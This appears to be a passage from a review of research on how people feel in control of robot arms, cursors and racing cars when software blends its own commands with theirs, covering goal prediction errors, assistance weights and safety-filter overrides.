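These pushes began 200 milliseconds after the hand had started to move, so the person had already chosen a target and set off. A device that acts before the person does breaks Wegner's first condition, that the intention comes first. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used electrical stimulation to contract people's muscles, looking for a compromise between faster reactions and feeling in control. When the stimulation came about 160 milliseconds after a visual signal, people reacted some 80 milliseconds faster than they could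 alone. They also felt more in control than with the timing such devices normally use. This suggests that operators more easily mistake help for their own movement when it arrives just after they start moving than when it sets the arm going.

### What leads people to take too much credit

The best-supported condition for feeling in control is a good outcome, because one experiment varied the outcome and little else. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot past obstacles to a target that kept switching unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching the target while it was white counted as success, and reaching it while it was blue counted as failure. People said they had been more in control after a success, though their movements were nearly identical either way. The colour came too late to affect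 how the steering felt at the time, so it must have changed their judgment afterwards.

A shared goal also helps, but the robot has to reach it in a way the operator recognises. Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe a remote operation system for a construction machine. When the system combined the operator's path with an ideal path, operators performed better than with manual operation and felt about as much in control. Their sense of control dropped sharply when it assisted toward the goal without combining the paths. Operators could also feel less in control of an arm that fetches the right cup but goes around the wrong side of a box to get it.

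A movement can deviate fairly far from what a person intended before they feel less in control of it. Fribourg and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which turning the visible movement by 22 degrees did not reduce the sense of agency. An equal blend turns the motion by about the same angle when the operator pushes straight ahead and the robot's command points diagonally left. But the people in that study saw a virtual body from a first-person view. An operator who watches a metal arm through a camera may be quicker to feel that a movement isn't their own, or may be less able to judge its direction.

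Unlike the other conditions, delay lowers felt control overall. Without help, Wen's students felt less in control at 700 milliseconds than at 100, even though the dot carried out every command, so they were underrating their own control. With delay, people take too much credit only when they have help that works and can no longer match their commands to the movements, so they judge by the result instead. Operators often face such lags when they control a robot over a long distance.

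Suppose an operator on a slow connection pushes 10 degrees to the right of a cup, and the robot, with a weight of 0.8, commands a motion straight at it. The arm moves 2 degrees to the right of the cup, only 8 degrees away from the push. The operator will probably feel that they aimed well, because both commands are meant to reach the cup, the deviation is small, the arm gets there, and the lag hides the remaining difference. If they then decide they want the fork instead and push to the right, the arm barely turns, and their sense of control may drop within a second or two, although the robot's weight has not changed.

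## Can operators of robot arms tell how much the robot is helping?

Collier and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 24 people, most of them under 31. The participants knew that the arm could help, and during training the researchers explained the robot's weight (its share of control) and let them vary it with a dial. Each person then made five pairs of attempts to steer the gripper to a small can of tomato paste, without the dial and without knowing the weights. One weight in each pair was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the other differed from it by between 0 and 0.4.

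When the weights differed by 0.2 or more, most people correctly picked the attempt with more help. When they differed by 0.1, most people called the attempts equal. On average, people got three of the five comparisons right, while guessing among the three possible answers would give about 1.7. Collier and colleagues place the threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, but each person judged each difference only once, so this threshold describes the group better than any one operator.

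People had more evidence of the robot's share when they steered further from the robot's direction. If someone pushes the stick fully in a direction 30 degrees from the robot's, the arm moves 6 degrees off the push when the robot's weight is 0.2 and 12 degrees off when it is 0.4. If the push is 10 degrees from the robot's direction, the same change in weight turns the arm by only 2 degrees. Speed gave almost no clue, because the stick set it for most of the reach.

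### Felt control on the arm

After each pair, participants also rated four statements about their control of the second attempt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings on all four fell as the robot's weight rose, mostly in the middle of the range. Ratings did not clearly differ between weights of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1, on any of the statements, but they did between every other pair of weights. The statistical tests treat the 120 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied five of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, the drop is large enough that the overall trend is hardly in doubt.

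People also tended to feel more in control when the gripper took a longer, less efficient path (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between efficiency and the sense of agency. But the weight affects both, since at a weight of 1 the path is short and the person has no say in its direction. The correlation therefore doesn't show that an efficient path itself makes people feel less in control. In some attempts at high weights, people took nearly the shortest path and still gave ratings above the midpoint.

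Operators tended to feel less in control when the angle between their push and the arm's motion was larger, as the comparator account predicts. But the angle usually grows with the robot's weight in the blend, so these data can't show whether operators were responding to the angle itself or to some other sign of the robot's influence.

### What people did with a dial

In the second half of the study, participants set the weight themselves. Each made eight recorded attempts, four at grasping a tall, thin bottle and four at lifting a golf ball off a tee, which requires more exact alignment. A monitor displayed the current weight, and the researchers told participants that speed did not matter.

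The dial started at 0.5 each time, and the average weight was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent of the 192 attempts. It was around 1 in 20.3 percent and at 0 in 4.7 percent. People left the dial unchanged throughout 66.7 percent of attempts, although they could have set it before they began. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the default may have biased people toward 0.5, and suspect that turning a dial while steering was too much work for many.

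The reported share of attempts with a noticeable change of weight, 15.6 percent, is probably too low. An attempt counts only if the weight's standard deviation over the attempt is at least 0.1, and a single change of 0.2 reaches that only if it comes exactly halfway through.

When people set the weight with the dial, they ran about a fifth of their attempts near full robot control of direction, even though high weights had made them feel less in control in the first half of the study. People may mind handing over direction less when they choose to do it, or some may care more about getting the golf ball. The dial settings are only weak evidence of which weight people like best.

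### Less control, but sometimes a better tool

Javdani and colleagues also found that people's preferences did not simply follow how much control they felt they had. Their two studies compared hindsight optimization, which helps from the start without settling on one goal, with a blend that waits to help until it can confidently predict the person's goal.

In the first study, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The researchers did not explain either method. People finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization than with the blend, and they noticed that they were faster. But they felt more in control with the blend and tended to prefer it, although the preference was not statistically clear with so few participants. One person wrote of hindsight optimization, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its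 own".

Blending and hindsight optimization differed more in whether people felt in control than in whether the robot did what they wanted. For some people, then, the arm did the right thing even though they didn't feel in control of it. The recordings suggest one reason people preferred different methods. Those who preferred the blend had often pushed against the help from hindsight optimization, as if the robot were taking a different route from the one they had in mind. Some who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work.

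The second study used a harder task. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 to position a fork, held by a Kinova Mico arm, above a bite of food. The joystick had only two axes, so they pressed a button to switch between three sets of movements. They tried direct control, the blend, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot also chose the bite. The researchers told them beforehand only that the robot might help or take over completely.

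People felt less in control with each increase in help, and every difference was statistically significant. Even so, they liked hindsight optimization better than the blend and ranked it higher. They succeeded more often with it than with the blend or direct control, and eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch joystick modes while using it. The blend made people feel less in control than direct control did, with no detectable gain in success or speed. Its help usually came after the hardest part, turning the fork to point down, and one participant complained that "most of the hard work was done by me". Operators may accept losing some control, but only if the help comes during the difficult part of the task.

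People's comments about failures differed from their ratings. Of the eight people who failed to spear a bite under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once under direct control, but only two of them commented on their own performance. Others faulted the system, the joystick or their view of the plate. With the two shared methods, people did not blame the system for mistakes such as a misaligned fork, even when the algorithm had caused them. So people can feel they have less control and still overlook the software's part in a particular error.

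### Help timed to a person's reactions

*Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) tests whether help feels more like one's own action when it arrives at the moment the person would have reacted without it. The wearer of a body-powered prosthesis closes the artificial hand by moving the opposite shoulder, which pulls a cable, and feels the grip force through the harness.

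Twenty people without limb loss used a harness connected to a motor and a simulated gripper. A virtual object began to slip at an unpredictable moment, and they had to stop it as fast as they could. In seven of the eight conditions, software added a closing movement that started between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began. That movement alone was enough to stop the object.

Immediate help shortened the fall by an average of 25 centimetres. Help after 500 milliseconds shortened it by 2.5 centimetres, and help after 600 milliseconds made no detectable difference. People's median reaction time was 380 milliseconds. Among the conditions with help, people felt most in control on average at delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds, though Davis and colleagues did not test those delays directly against the others. When help came before a person's usual reaction time, later help went with a stronger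 feeling of control (r = 0.63). The trend seemed to reverse for help that came after that time, but that result was not statistically clear.

At every delay, people noticed the help and felt less in control than they did without it. They also believed that the help improved their performance, even at 600 milliseconds, when it did not. This suggests that people's belief that they have done well is not enough to make them feel more in control.

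### Why did help raise felt control on screens?

In the screen experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Ueda and colleagues, help sometimes made people feel more in control. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the software did | Told about the help? | Felt control compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ignored wrong turns of a dot | No | Higher at delays of 400 and 700 ms, no clear difference at 100 ms |
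| Ueda and colleagues | Reduced a cursor's tracking error | No | Higher at 33%, no clear difference from 66% to 90%, lower at 95% and above |
| Collier and colleagues | Turned an arm's motion toward an object | Yes | No clear difference at a weight of 0.25, lower from 0.5 |
| Javdani and colleagues, feeding | Moved a fork toward food | Only that the robot might help | Lower with every method |
| Davis and colleagues | Closed a gripper | Yes | Lower at every delay |

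The tracking task and the Collier study conflict mainly at weights between about 0.5 and 0.9, where people felt less in control of the arm but not of the cursor. In both, a small robot share did no detectable harm and a nearly complete one lowered felt control. On-screen tasks do not reliably preserve felt control, however. *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* describes another cursor task, in which people's sense of agency fell sharply with every reduction in their share of control.

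Wen's participants felt more in control with help only when the dot responded late, which suggests that a delay makes people judge their control by results. But at the shortest delay, the help did not detectably improve their performance, so they had no better result to judge by. Ueda and colleagues added no delay and still found that participants felt more in control at 33 percent automation. Delay can therefore contribute, but help can make people feel more in control without added delay.

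A broader explanation fits better, that people rely on the outcome when they can't easily check the motion against their command. Ueda's participants had to find the middle of a bar that kept changing width, and never saw where their own joystick position would have put the cursor. Someone who pushes a stick forward and sees a gripper go left can compare the two much more easily. Davis and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that the harness let people feel what the gripper was doing. Neither Collier nor Javdani varied the arm's lag, so the idea remains untested on robot arms.

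Wen's software only discarded some of the person's turns of the dot, and most of those were mistakes by the person's own standards. The robot in the Collier study influenced the route itself by pulling every push toward a straight line. A person may have good reasons to approach a can in some other way, such as lining up sideways first and then moving forward, so a movement the software treats as an error may be part of the person's plan.

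This explanation fits the participants who pushed against hindsight optimization and the operators of the remote construction machine, who felt much less in control when the machine did not combine its path with theirs. But Ueda's software also moved the cursor by itself, and at moderate levels this did not make people feel less in control. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of help on the same task with equally large corrections.

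People generally feel less in control when the motion deviates more from their own. In the shared virtual body that Fribourg and colleagues tested, the correlation between felt control and the distance from the real hand to the virtual one was about −0.84. The same robot weight can produce very different deviations, depending on what the person does. A weight of 0.9 changes little if the person is already tracking well, while 0.5 can turn an arm by 45 degrees if the person pushes at right angles to the robot's direction.

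People's sense of control depends on whether the software's deviation from their input helps them, as well as on how large the deviation is. Ueda and colleagues also tested software that increased people's tracking error. People felt more in control when the software cut their error by 33 percent than when it raised it by 33 percent, and the same was true at 66 percent. For a given tracking error, a cut and an increase of the same percentage moved the cursor equally far from where the joystick alone would have put it.

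People do not always feel more in control when their share of control increases. In *ShareYourReality* (2024), an experiment in which two people shared a virtual body, participants felt more in control when their share went from 25 to 50 percent, but less when it went from 50 to 75 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the steady rise that Fribourg and colleagues found.

The weakest explanation for the different results is that Collier's participants knew about the help, while Wen's and Ueda's did not. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found that help made people feel more in control even when they knew about it. Pagliari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judgments of agency followed performance although people knew that outside factors were largely responsible. In the assisted-mouse experiment reviewed in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, mild help left intentional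 binding intact even though people noticed the help. Javdani's participants felt less in control even though they had received no explanation of the methods.

Whether operators notice the robot's help may depend more on what they are looking for than on what they know. Anyone who expected to compare the assistance in Collier's pairs of attempts would watch for the robot's influence. In the follow-up by Wen and colleagues, the instruction to watch for failed key presses may have had a similar effect.

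The wording of the statements explains less, because Collier's participants gave lower ratings at high weights both for whether they were controlling the arm and for whether it moved as they wanted. Looking for assistance can't account for Javdani's results, because the researchers never asked people to compare amounts of help.

Another possibility is that help raises people's sense of control only when that sense is not already high. Davis and colleagues propose this for their gripper, which people already felt they controlled well. It may also apply to Collier's short reaches toward a can. It is less convincing for the feeding task, where direct control was difficult and hindsight optimization clearly improved performance.

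### From students to trained and disabled operators

Most of these participants used an unfamiliar device for an hour or two. Trained operators might notice the robot's help more, because they may predict the arm's motion more exactly and detect smaller deviations. They might also notice it less, if they get used to how the robot behaves and see its help as part of how the tool works. One of Javdani's participants disliked hindsight optimization at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. All ten people in that study had general experience with robots, which did not prevent the loss of felt control. But none of them had used the system before, and six recorded grasps are too few to show the effect of months of daily use.

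Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently, but they cite two studies that suggest control matters to these users too. In one, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks. At the end, those using manual control were more satisfied on average than those using full autonomy, although autonomy took much less effort. Javdani and colleagues add that completion times were indistinguishable. In the other study, on robot-assisted feeding, people with mobility impairments tended to prefer methods that gave them more control, even though these took more effort.

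Both studies concern what people prefer, and neither shows whether disabled users can detect the robot's weight in a blend. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the conditions needed to test this. Two people paralysed in all four limbs moved a robot arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. They had full control of the hand's position until it came within about 25 centimetres of a stable grasp. The robot's weight then rose from about 0.01 to 0.75 halfway to the grasp and 0.999 at the grasp.

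Downey and colleagues did not tell their two participants which blocks of trials included help. Both succeeded more often with help and rated the task as easier. One of them also lifted one of two neighbouring cubes in 92 percent of attempts, so the help did not stop him from carrying out his own choice. But difficulty ratings can fall whether or not a person notices the robot's share. The participants also steered with brain signals, which are harder to compare with the arm's motion than hand movements are, so even a clear answer from them might not apply to someone who steers by hand.

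Healthy volunteers may also be poor stand-ins for people who depend on robot arms in studies of how much control to give up. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 healthy adults direct simulated kitchen robots with brain signals, combined in most conditions with eye movements. The participants generally preferred full automation, which reduced their workload, and their sense of agency showed no clear difference between any two of the three levels of automation. Douglas and colleagues caution that people with severe motor impairments may respond differently. A volunteer puts up with a tiring interface for one session, while someone who depends on a robot arm has to live with the effort every day and may also have few other chances to do things without a carer.

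## What happens when the robot helps toward the wrong goal?

Operators hardly notice the robot's share of control when the software predicts their goal correctly, but it becomes obvious when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the robot's command has a weight of 0.6 and is to move straight toward a cup at full speed. If the operator decides against the cup and pulls the stick all the way back, the arm still moves forward at a fifth of full speed.

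*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a case in which a user wanted to open a drawer, but the robot's list of goals included only a notepad and some tape. The notepad lay next to the drawer, so the robot's help at first moved the arm closer to both. By the time the user turned toward the drawer, the software had high confidence that the notepad was the goal. The user's and the robot's commands then opposed each other, and the arm got stuck.

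A wrong prediction can look just like a right one until the paths to the two goals separate. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a dot toward one of two neighbouring targets, and paused each trial halfway to ask which target the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly in 54 percent of trials, barely better than chance.

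### Why pushing back can fail

If the operator's and robot's commands have the same top speed, the operator can't reverse the arm even with a full push once the robot's weight passes 0.5. The operator then depends on the software to treat the push as a correction and change its prediction of the goal.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, show why this can take a long time with the kind of goal inference that Javdani and colleagues use. Every command adds to a running score for each goal:

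ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the goal's probability before rescaling, and v measures how well the latest command fits that goal. ℓ has no limit. Suppose a cup and a fork start out equally likely, and each push toward the cup doubles its odds over the fork. After 50 pushes toward the cup, the operator needs 50 equally clear pushes toward the fork to make the two equally likely again.

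Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old score by a constant below 1 at each step, so that old evidence fades. With a constant of 0.9, seven pushes toward the fork would be enough to change the prediction, but a brief slip of the hand could then change it too. They leave it to later studies to test how users would react to this change.

The problem is worse when the operator's real goal is missing from the list, because the software divides all the probability among the goals it knows. Suppose only one person in a thousand reaching for the cup would take the operator's path, and only one in a hundred thousand reaching for the fork. The software gives the cup a probability of 99 percent, although the path fits neither goal well. A correction away from the cup can even raise that figure if the movement is even less likely in a reach for the fork. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational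 Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this by moving a simulated arm along the best path to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to nearly 1, and a rule based on that probability would have left the operator with no control. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) still describes the choice of candidate goals as critical.

Many systems lower the robot's weight when its commands and the operator's disagree, but this helps only if the weight drops enough. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) includes a rule of this kind among its comparison methods. With the paper's settings, at 95 percent confidence in the goal, the robot's weight is 0.94 when the commands agree and 0.85 when they are opposite. An operator who pushes directly against the robot's command therefore still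 gets only 15 percent of the blend.

In some learned systems, the operator can lose the ability to change the robot's goal with the stick. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes a system in which the stick selects the goal while the software's confidence about the goal is low, but adjusts only how the robot moves once that confidence is high. Simulated users who started toward the wrong cup and then changed their minds could not switch cups if they had waited too long. Adding a training term that rewarded the system for keeping other goals reachable with the stick largely fixed this.

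### Timid and aggressive help

The harm from a wrong prediction also depends on how strongly the robot acts on it. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with eight students, who steered a robot called HERB by moving their arms in front of a body-tracking system. After practising without help, the students had to grasp the farther of two objects, which was sometimes easy to grasp and sometimes hard.

In half of the tasks, the robot's command pointed at the correct object throughout. In the other half, it pointed at whichever object was closest to the operator's current pose, which at first was the wrong one. Everyone did every task both with timid help, which never took full control, and with aggressive help, which could.

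When the robot predicted the wrong goal, people clearly preferred timid help, whether the task was easy or hard. When the prediction was correct and the task was hard, everyone preferred aggressive help, and some said they appreciated its precision. Opinions were split on easy tasks with a correct prediction, where some people chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

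Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong prediction added 30 seconds, and a hard object added 23. Aggressive help was 19 seconds slower than timid help overall, but the robot was wrong half of the time. With a better predictor, aggressive help might be faster. The study also had too few participants to establish whether aggressive help toward the wrong goal adds more time on hard tasks than on easy ones.

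Basing confidence on distance probably made the errors worse, because people who passed the nearer object on the way to the farther one would have triggered the most help where they least wanted it. After seeing the robot make a mistake, people said they distrusted aggressive help and couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

### How people learn to steer against the help

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, report two studies of how people change their steering in response to assistance. In the first, 24 people used arrow keys to pop bubbles with a spiked ball that could cross the window in under a second. Each person played once without help, once with the robot's weight at 0.5, and once with it at 1, where the keys affected only the software's prediction of which bubble the player wanted.

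People popped more bubbles with each increase in help, and the strategies they described also changed. Without help, 16 of the 24 people mentioned a specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals. With a weight of 0.5, many aimed at clusters or steered only in a general direction. One person "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". With a weight of 1, ten described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight gave very little input. The recorded key presses fit these accounts, since people changed direction less as the help increased.

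The second study used a real robot arm in a public walkway, where 30 people tried to pick up one of two cups filled with candy. The cups were not on the software's list, and it steered instead toward three arbitrary points arranged in a triangle around them, which pulled the arm away from the cups. When the robot's weight was 0.5, people succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts.

Aronson and Short then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. For the 16 people who had succeeded at most once in four attempts, they cut the robot's weight to 0.2 and halved the arm's speed, and these people succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five best got a weight of 0.8 and a faster arm, and still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Everyone picked up a cup at least once, and people did slightly better with practice. But nobody tried the task without the misleading help, so the results don't show how much harder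 the help made it.

The successes at a weight of 0.8 are the most interesting, because the operator cannot overpower the robot there. *Control-Theoretic Analysis* suggests how people succeeded. In a simplified setting without obstacles, the help pulls the arm toward an average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. The operator can move that point by steering in ways that change the probabilities. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through its cruise control. Because the cups stood inside the triangle, some combination of probabilities would hold the arm over each one. Several people described finding such a spot, hovering there, and then lowering the gripper.

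If a cup had stood well outside the triangle, no setting would have held the arm over it, and at a high enough weight the operator couldn't have reached it at all. The success rates therefore show only that people can overcome wrong help when the layout allows it.

These people could describe their own strategies, and one said they had first moved the stick around to see how the arm responded. In the published answers, no one mentions the three points. But Aronson and Short asked about strategies and how much the task depended on the person's input, not about where the software was steering, so some participants may have worked that out without saying so. The study does show that people could compensate without being told where the help was aimed.

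Some operators may give in to the robot instead of compensating. *Rebellion and Obedience* (2019), on handheld robots, points out that people might change their own goal after seeing where the robot is going. A log would then record a correct prediction, even though the robot's movement had led the person to abandon a different goal.

### Giving control back when no goal fits

The remedy that Zurek and colleagues propose is to ask how well each goal explains the operator's path in absolute terms, as well as which goal explains it best. Goal inference usually fixes in advance how closely the software expects an operator to follow the best path. They estimate this number, β, separately for every goal:

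β = tk / 2E

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in each command, and E is the extra cost of the operator's path compared with the best path to that goal. The version they used adds a constant to E, which keeps β from growing very large when the path is almost perfect. The robot's weight is 1 − 1/β for the most likely goal, or zero if β is below 1.

After 20 steps with three-dimensional commands, an extra cost of 5 gives a β of 6 and gives the robot a weight of 0.83. If the extra cost is 40, β is 0.75 and the operator has full control, even if this goal is by far the best on the list. The cut-off at 1 is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the units in which the designer measures cost.

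When β is low for every goal, the robot can also ask for demonstrations and learn the missing task. Zurek and colleagues tested the method with 11 people, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-joint arm because the pandemic prevented tests on a real one. The participants had to reach a listed goal, reach an unlisted goal, and pour from a cup at an unlisted place. The study compared the method with unassisted control and with a blend that set the blending weight by distance to the predicted goal.

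For the listed goal, the new method did about as well as the blend, and both beat steering without help. For the two unlisted tasks, people using the new method made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the blend. They did about as well as without help, which is the most one can expect when the robot stops helping. Participants rated the new method poorly on these tasks until it had learned each one from five demonstrations.

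In the study's pouring task, the ordinary blend produced the most economical motion, apparently because it pulled people smoothly to a goal where they could not pour. An engineer who looked only at the smoothness or economy of the path would therefore have picked the system that stopped people from doing the task.

The method can also confuse a new goal with poor steering. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator heading for a listed goal might look like someone attempting something new. The robot would then withdraw its help from a person with a severe tremor, who may need it most. Jonnavittula and Losey address a similar problem by training a separate network to recognise familiar behaviour. In their simulations, the robot kept helping with a known task when the steering became noisier, though simulated noise only roughly approximates a tremor.

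### Wrong goals, unexpected paths and sudden changes of weight

Users of Robot Trajectron V2, Song and colleagues' navigation system, sometimes found that it overrode them. In a simulation, 26 novices used arrow keys to drive a robot past obstacles to a target, with other possible targets nearby to mislead the software. Each drove 20 runs with this system, 20 without help, and 20 with hindsight optimization plus a method that pushes the robot away from obstacles.

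| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Hindsight optimization with obstacle avoidance | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

Robot Trajectron V2 prevented every collision, and 19 people liked it best. But in 2.7 percent of runs, they had not reached the target after 100 key presses. In some of the failures Song and colleagues show, the software assigned too much confidence to a wrong target and trapped the robot near it. In others, the person tried to go around an obstacle on a different side and the software blocked the move.

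In either case, the person presses a key and sees that the robot doesn't follow the command, but the best response depends on the cause. Going along with the software makes things worse if it has the wrong goal, but may be the quickest way to reach the right goal if the software is only taking an unexpected path. Song and colleagues blame both kinds of failure on their training data, which came from a path-planning program instead of people. They expect that training on each user's own driving would prevent these failures, but they have not tried it.

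A change of goal during a movement is especially hard for the system to handle, because its prediction was right until then. Song and colleagues tested this with a monkey that steered through electrodes implanted in its brain. When the target stayed fixed and an obstacle was in the way, the system had raised two monkeys' success rate from 42.0 to 71.5 percent. When the target jumped about halfway through the movement, one of these monkeys succeeded in 67.4 percent of trials with the system and 79.7 percent without it. The failures came mostly from late corrections, which the software overrode because its confidence estimate for the old target was already high.

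Unexpected paths can bother people even when they reach their goal. In the keyboard study, only one person preferred hindsight optimization. Participants called it "too aggressive" and said it approached the target in ways they didn't want, and some paused to work out what it was doing. They also felt less safe with it than without help, although collisions were about equally common. The method's obstacle avoidance sometimes made the robot bounce in narrow gaps, so the choice of path was probably not the only problem. Operators in *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) felt resistance when they left the suggested route, but that system then recalculated its route to follow theirs.

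A robot can also have the right goal and be bad at reaching it. Du and colleagues had 12 people pick up and stack small objects, half the time with objects unlike those in the robot's training. When the robot's share of control depended mainly on confidence in the goal, people succeeded in 44 percent of trials, compared with 83 percent when they steered alone. Success rose to 92 percent when the share also depended on how consistently the robot planned its motion. The software planned the same movement four times and reduced the robot's share if the plans differed or were jerky. The gain over steering alone is less certain than the gain over the confidence-based rule, because everyone steered alone first and had more practice by the time they got help.

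A sudden change in the robot's weight can surprise an operator even when the goal and path stay the same. If the operator holds the stick straight ahead and the robot's command points 30 degrees to the left, a jump in weight from 0 to 1 turns the arm 30 degrees at once. The operator may mistake this for a new prediction.

Handing control back can be just as abrupt. If an operator is steering right to cancel the robot's pull to the left, and the software detects that it has the wrong goal and drops its weight to zero, the arm suddenly swings right. To the operator, this correction looks like a new mistake. None of these experiments varied how abruptly the weight changed while keeping the goal and path the same, so it is unclear how much of people's surprise comes from the change in weight alone.

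## Do safety overrides surprise the person in control?

A safety filter can replace an operator's whole command in a single control step, so an override can be at least as abrupt as a jump in the robot's share of blended control. In their racing study, Oh and colleagues aimed to reduce "automation surprise", a term from research on airline cockpits. They compared a last-resort filter with their own smoother barrier filter, which steps in earlier, on the same track.

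### Two filters on a racetrack

The 83 drivers were unpaid volunteers who typically could drive but had never raced. Each used a rig with a steering wheel and pedals to drive a BMW around a simulated Silverstone circuit, with a less powerful Mazda on the track to encourage overtaking. Oh and colleagues gave 29 people the smooth filter, 29 the last-resort filter and 25 no filter, keeping average experience similar across the groups.

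Each driver completed three sessions. In the first, they drove for five minutes without help and knew they had none. In the second, they drove for ten minutes with their group's filter or with none, knowing only that they might receive AI assistance. The third was another five minutes without help. After each session, they rated statements about the drive on a scale from 1 to 5.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate danger, so they differed only in how they intervened. The last-resort filter handed control to a fallback, a second network trained only to keep the car safe. The smooth filter tested 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the fallback's command, and executed the mixture closest to the driver's command among those that passed the safety test. Its overrides were therefore also blends, with a weight that the filter could change 30 times a second.

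The smooth filter changed commands more often than the last-resort filter (30.3 percent of the session compared with 19.7 percent), but its changes were smaller on average. The average input modification was 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the last-resort filter. If these averages include the moments when the filter did nothing, as the histogram published with them does, the average override changed the command by about 0.6 with the smooth filter and 1.5 with the last-resort filter.

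Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no accidents. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but the difference in collisions was not statistically significant. They also had fewer accidents than the last-resort group, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the second session, people felt significantly more in control with the smooth filter than with the last-resort filter. Unassisted drivers gave the highest ratings on average, but the difference between them and the smooth group was not significant. The last-resort group felt less in control in the second session than in the first. Drivers also found the ride less jerky with the smooth filter than with the last-resort filter, and the smooth group was more satisfied with the race than either of the other groups.

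Drivers then rated the AI assistant itself. Those with the smooth filter rated it significantly more trustworthy and competent than unassisted drivers rated theirs. Ratings of the last-resort filter fell in between and did not clearly differ from either. The only significant difference in predictability was that drivers with the last-resort filter found their assistant less predictable than unassisted drivers found theirs. Oh and colleagues suspect that drivers trusted the last-resort filter less because they could not anticipate when or how it would step in.

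That explanation is plausible, but the last-resort overrides were late, large and unrelated to what the driver was doing. The fallback network was also jerky, because its training never rewarded smoothness. Since these features occurred together, this study can't show which of them caused the surprise. A late override that braked smoothly might surprise people much less.

### Did drivers miss the gentle overrides?

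These results could mean that drivers don't notice small overrides. The smooth filter intervened for nearly a third of the session, yet people using it felt about as much in control as those with no filter.

However, the screen displayed every change that either filter made. Horizontal arrows showed corrections to the steering, vertical arrows showed corrections to the throttle and brakes, and longer arrows meant larger corrections. A driver approaching a hairpin may well not look at an arrow, and none of the study's 16 statements asked whether people had noticed an override. They may have missed the small overrides, or they may have seen the arrows and agreed with the corrections.

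The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the smooth group felt as much in control as the unassisted group. With 29 people in one group and 25 in the other, a simple comparison of second-session scores would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The smooth filter could have modestly reduced drivers' sense of control without the study detecting it.

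The measure of surprise is the weakest part. Drivers rated two statements, that the assistant's actions "were predictable" and that they "surprised me at times", and Oh and colleagues averaged the answers after reversing the second. This makes sense only if people who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures that kind of consistency, was only 0.175 for this pair, compared with 0.716 for the pair about control. For two statements whose ratings vary equally, alpha depends on the correlation r between them:

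alpha = 2r / (1 + r)

An alpha of 0.175 means a correlation of about 0.1, so the two answers were almost unrelated. For the statements about control, the correlation is about 0.56. A driver could sensibly agree with both statements, because the filter might brake predictably before every sharp bend and still startle the driver each time. Separate results for the statement about surprise would be more informative than the average.

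The unassisted drivers were also rating an assistant that did not exist. An assistant that never acts has few chances to surprise anyone, so it is hard for a real filter to be rated more predictable. It is easier for one to be rated more trustworthy, because the unassisted drivers had just had a series of accidents that nothing prevented. Comparing the two real filters is fairer. Between these, Oh and colleagues report a clear difference in how much control drivers felt they had, but none in predictability or trust.

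Smoother overrides also take some control away from the driver. The smooth filter's setting, γ, is the fraction of the current safety margin that must remain after each step. Oh and colleagues tried ten values from 0 to 0.9 with a trained AI driver in place of a person. At higher values the ride was smoother, but the filter changed the driver's inputs more on average. They had already chosen 0.7 for the human drivers after trying the simulator themselves.

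### Driving without the filter again

In the second session, both groups with a filter improved their lap times more than the unassisted group, and only the smooth group averaged under three minutes. Both filter groups slowed down when they lost the filter in the third session, and were then slightly slower than the unassisted drivers, whose times had kept falling. None of these differences was significant, but Oh and colleagues see a possible sign of over-reliance.

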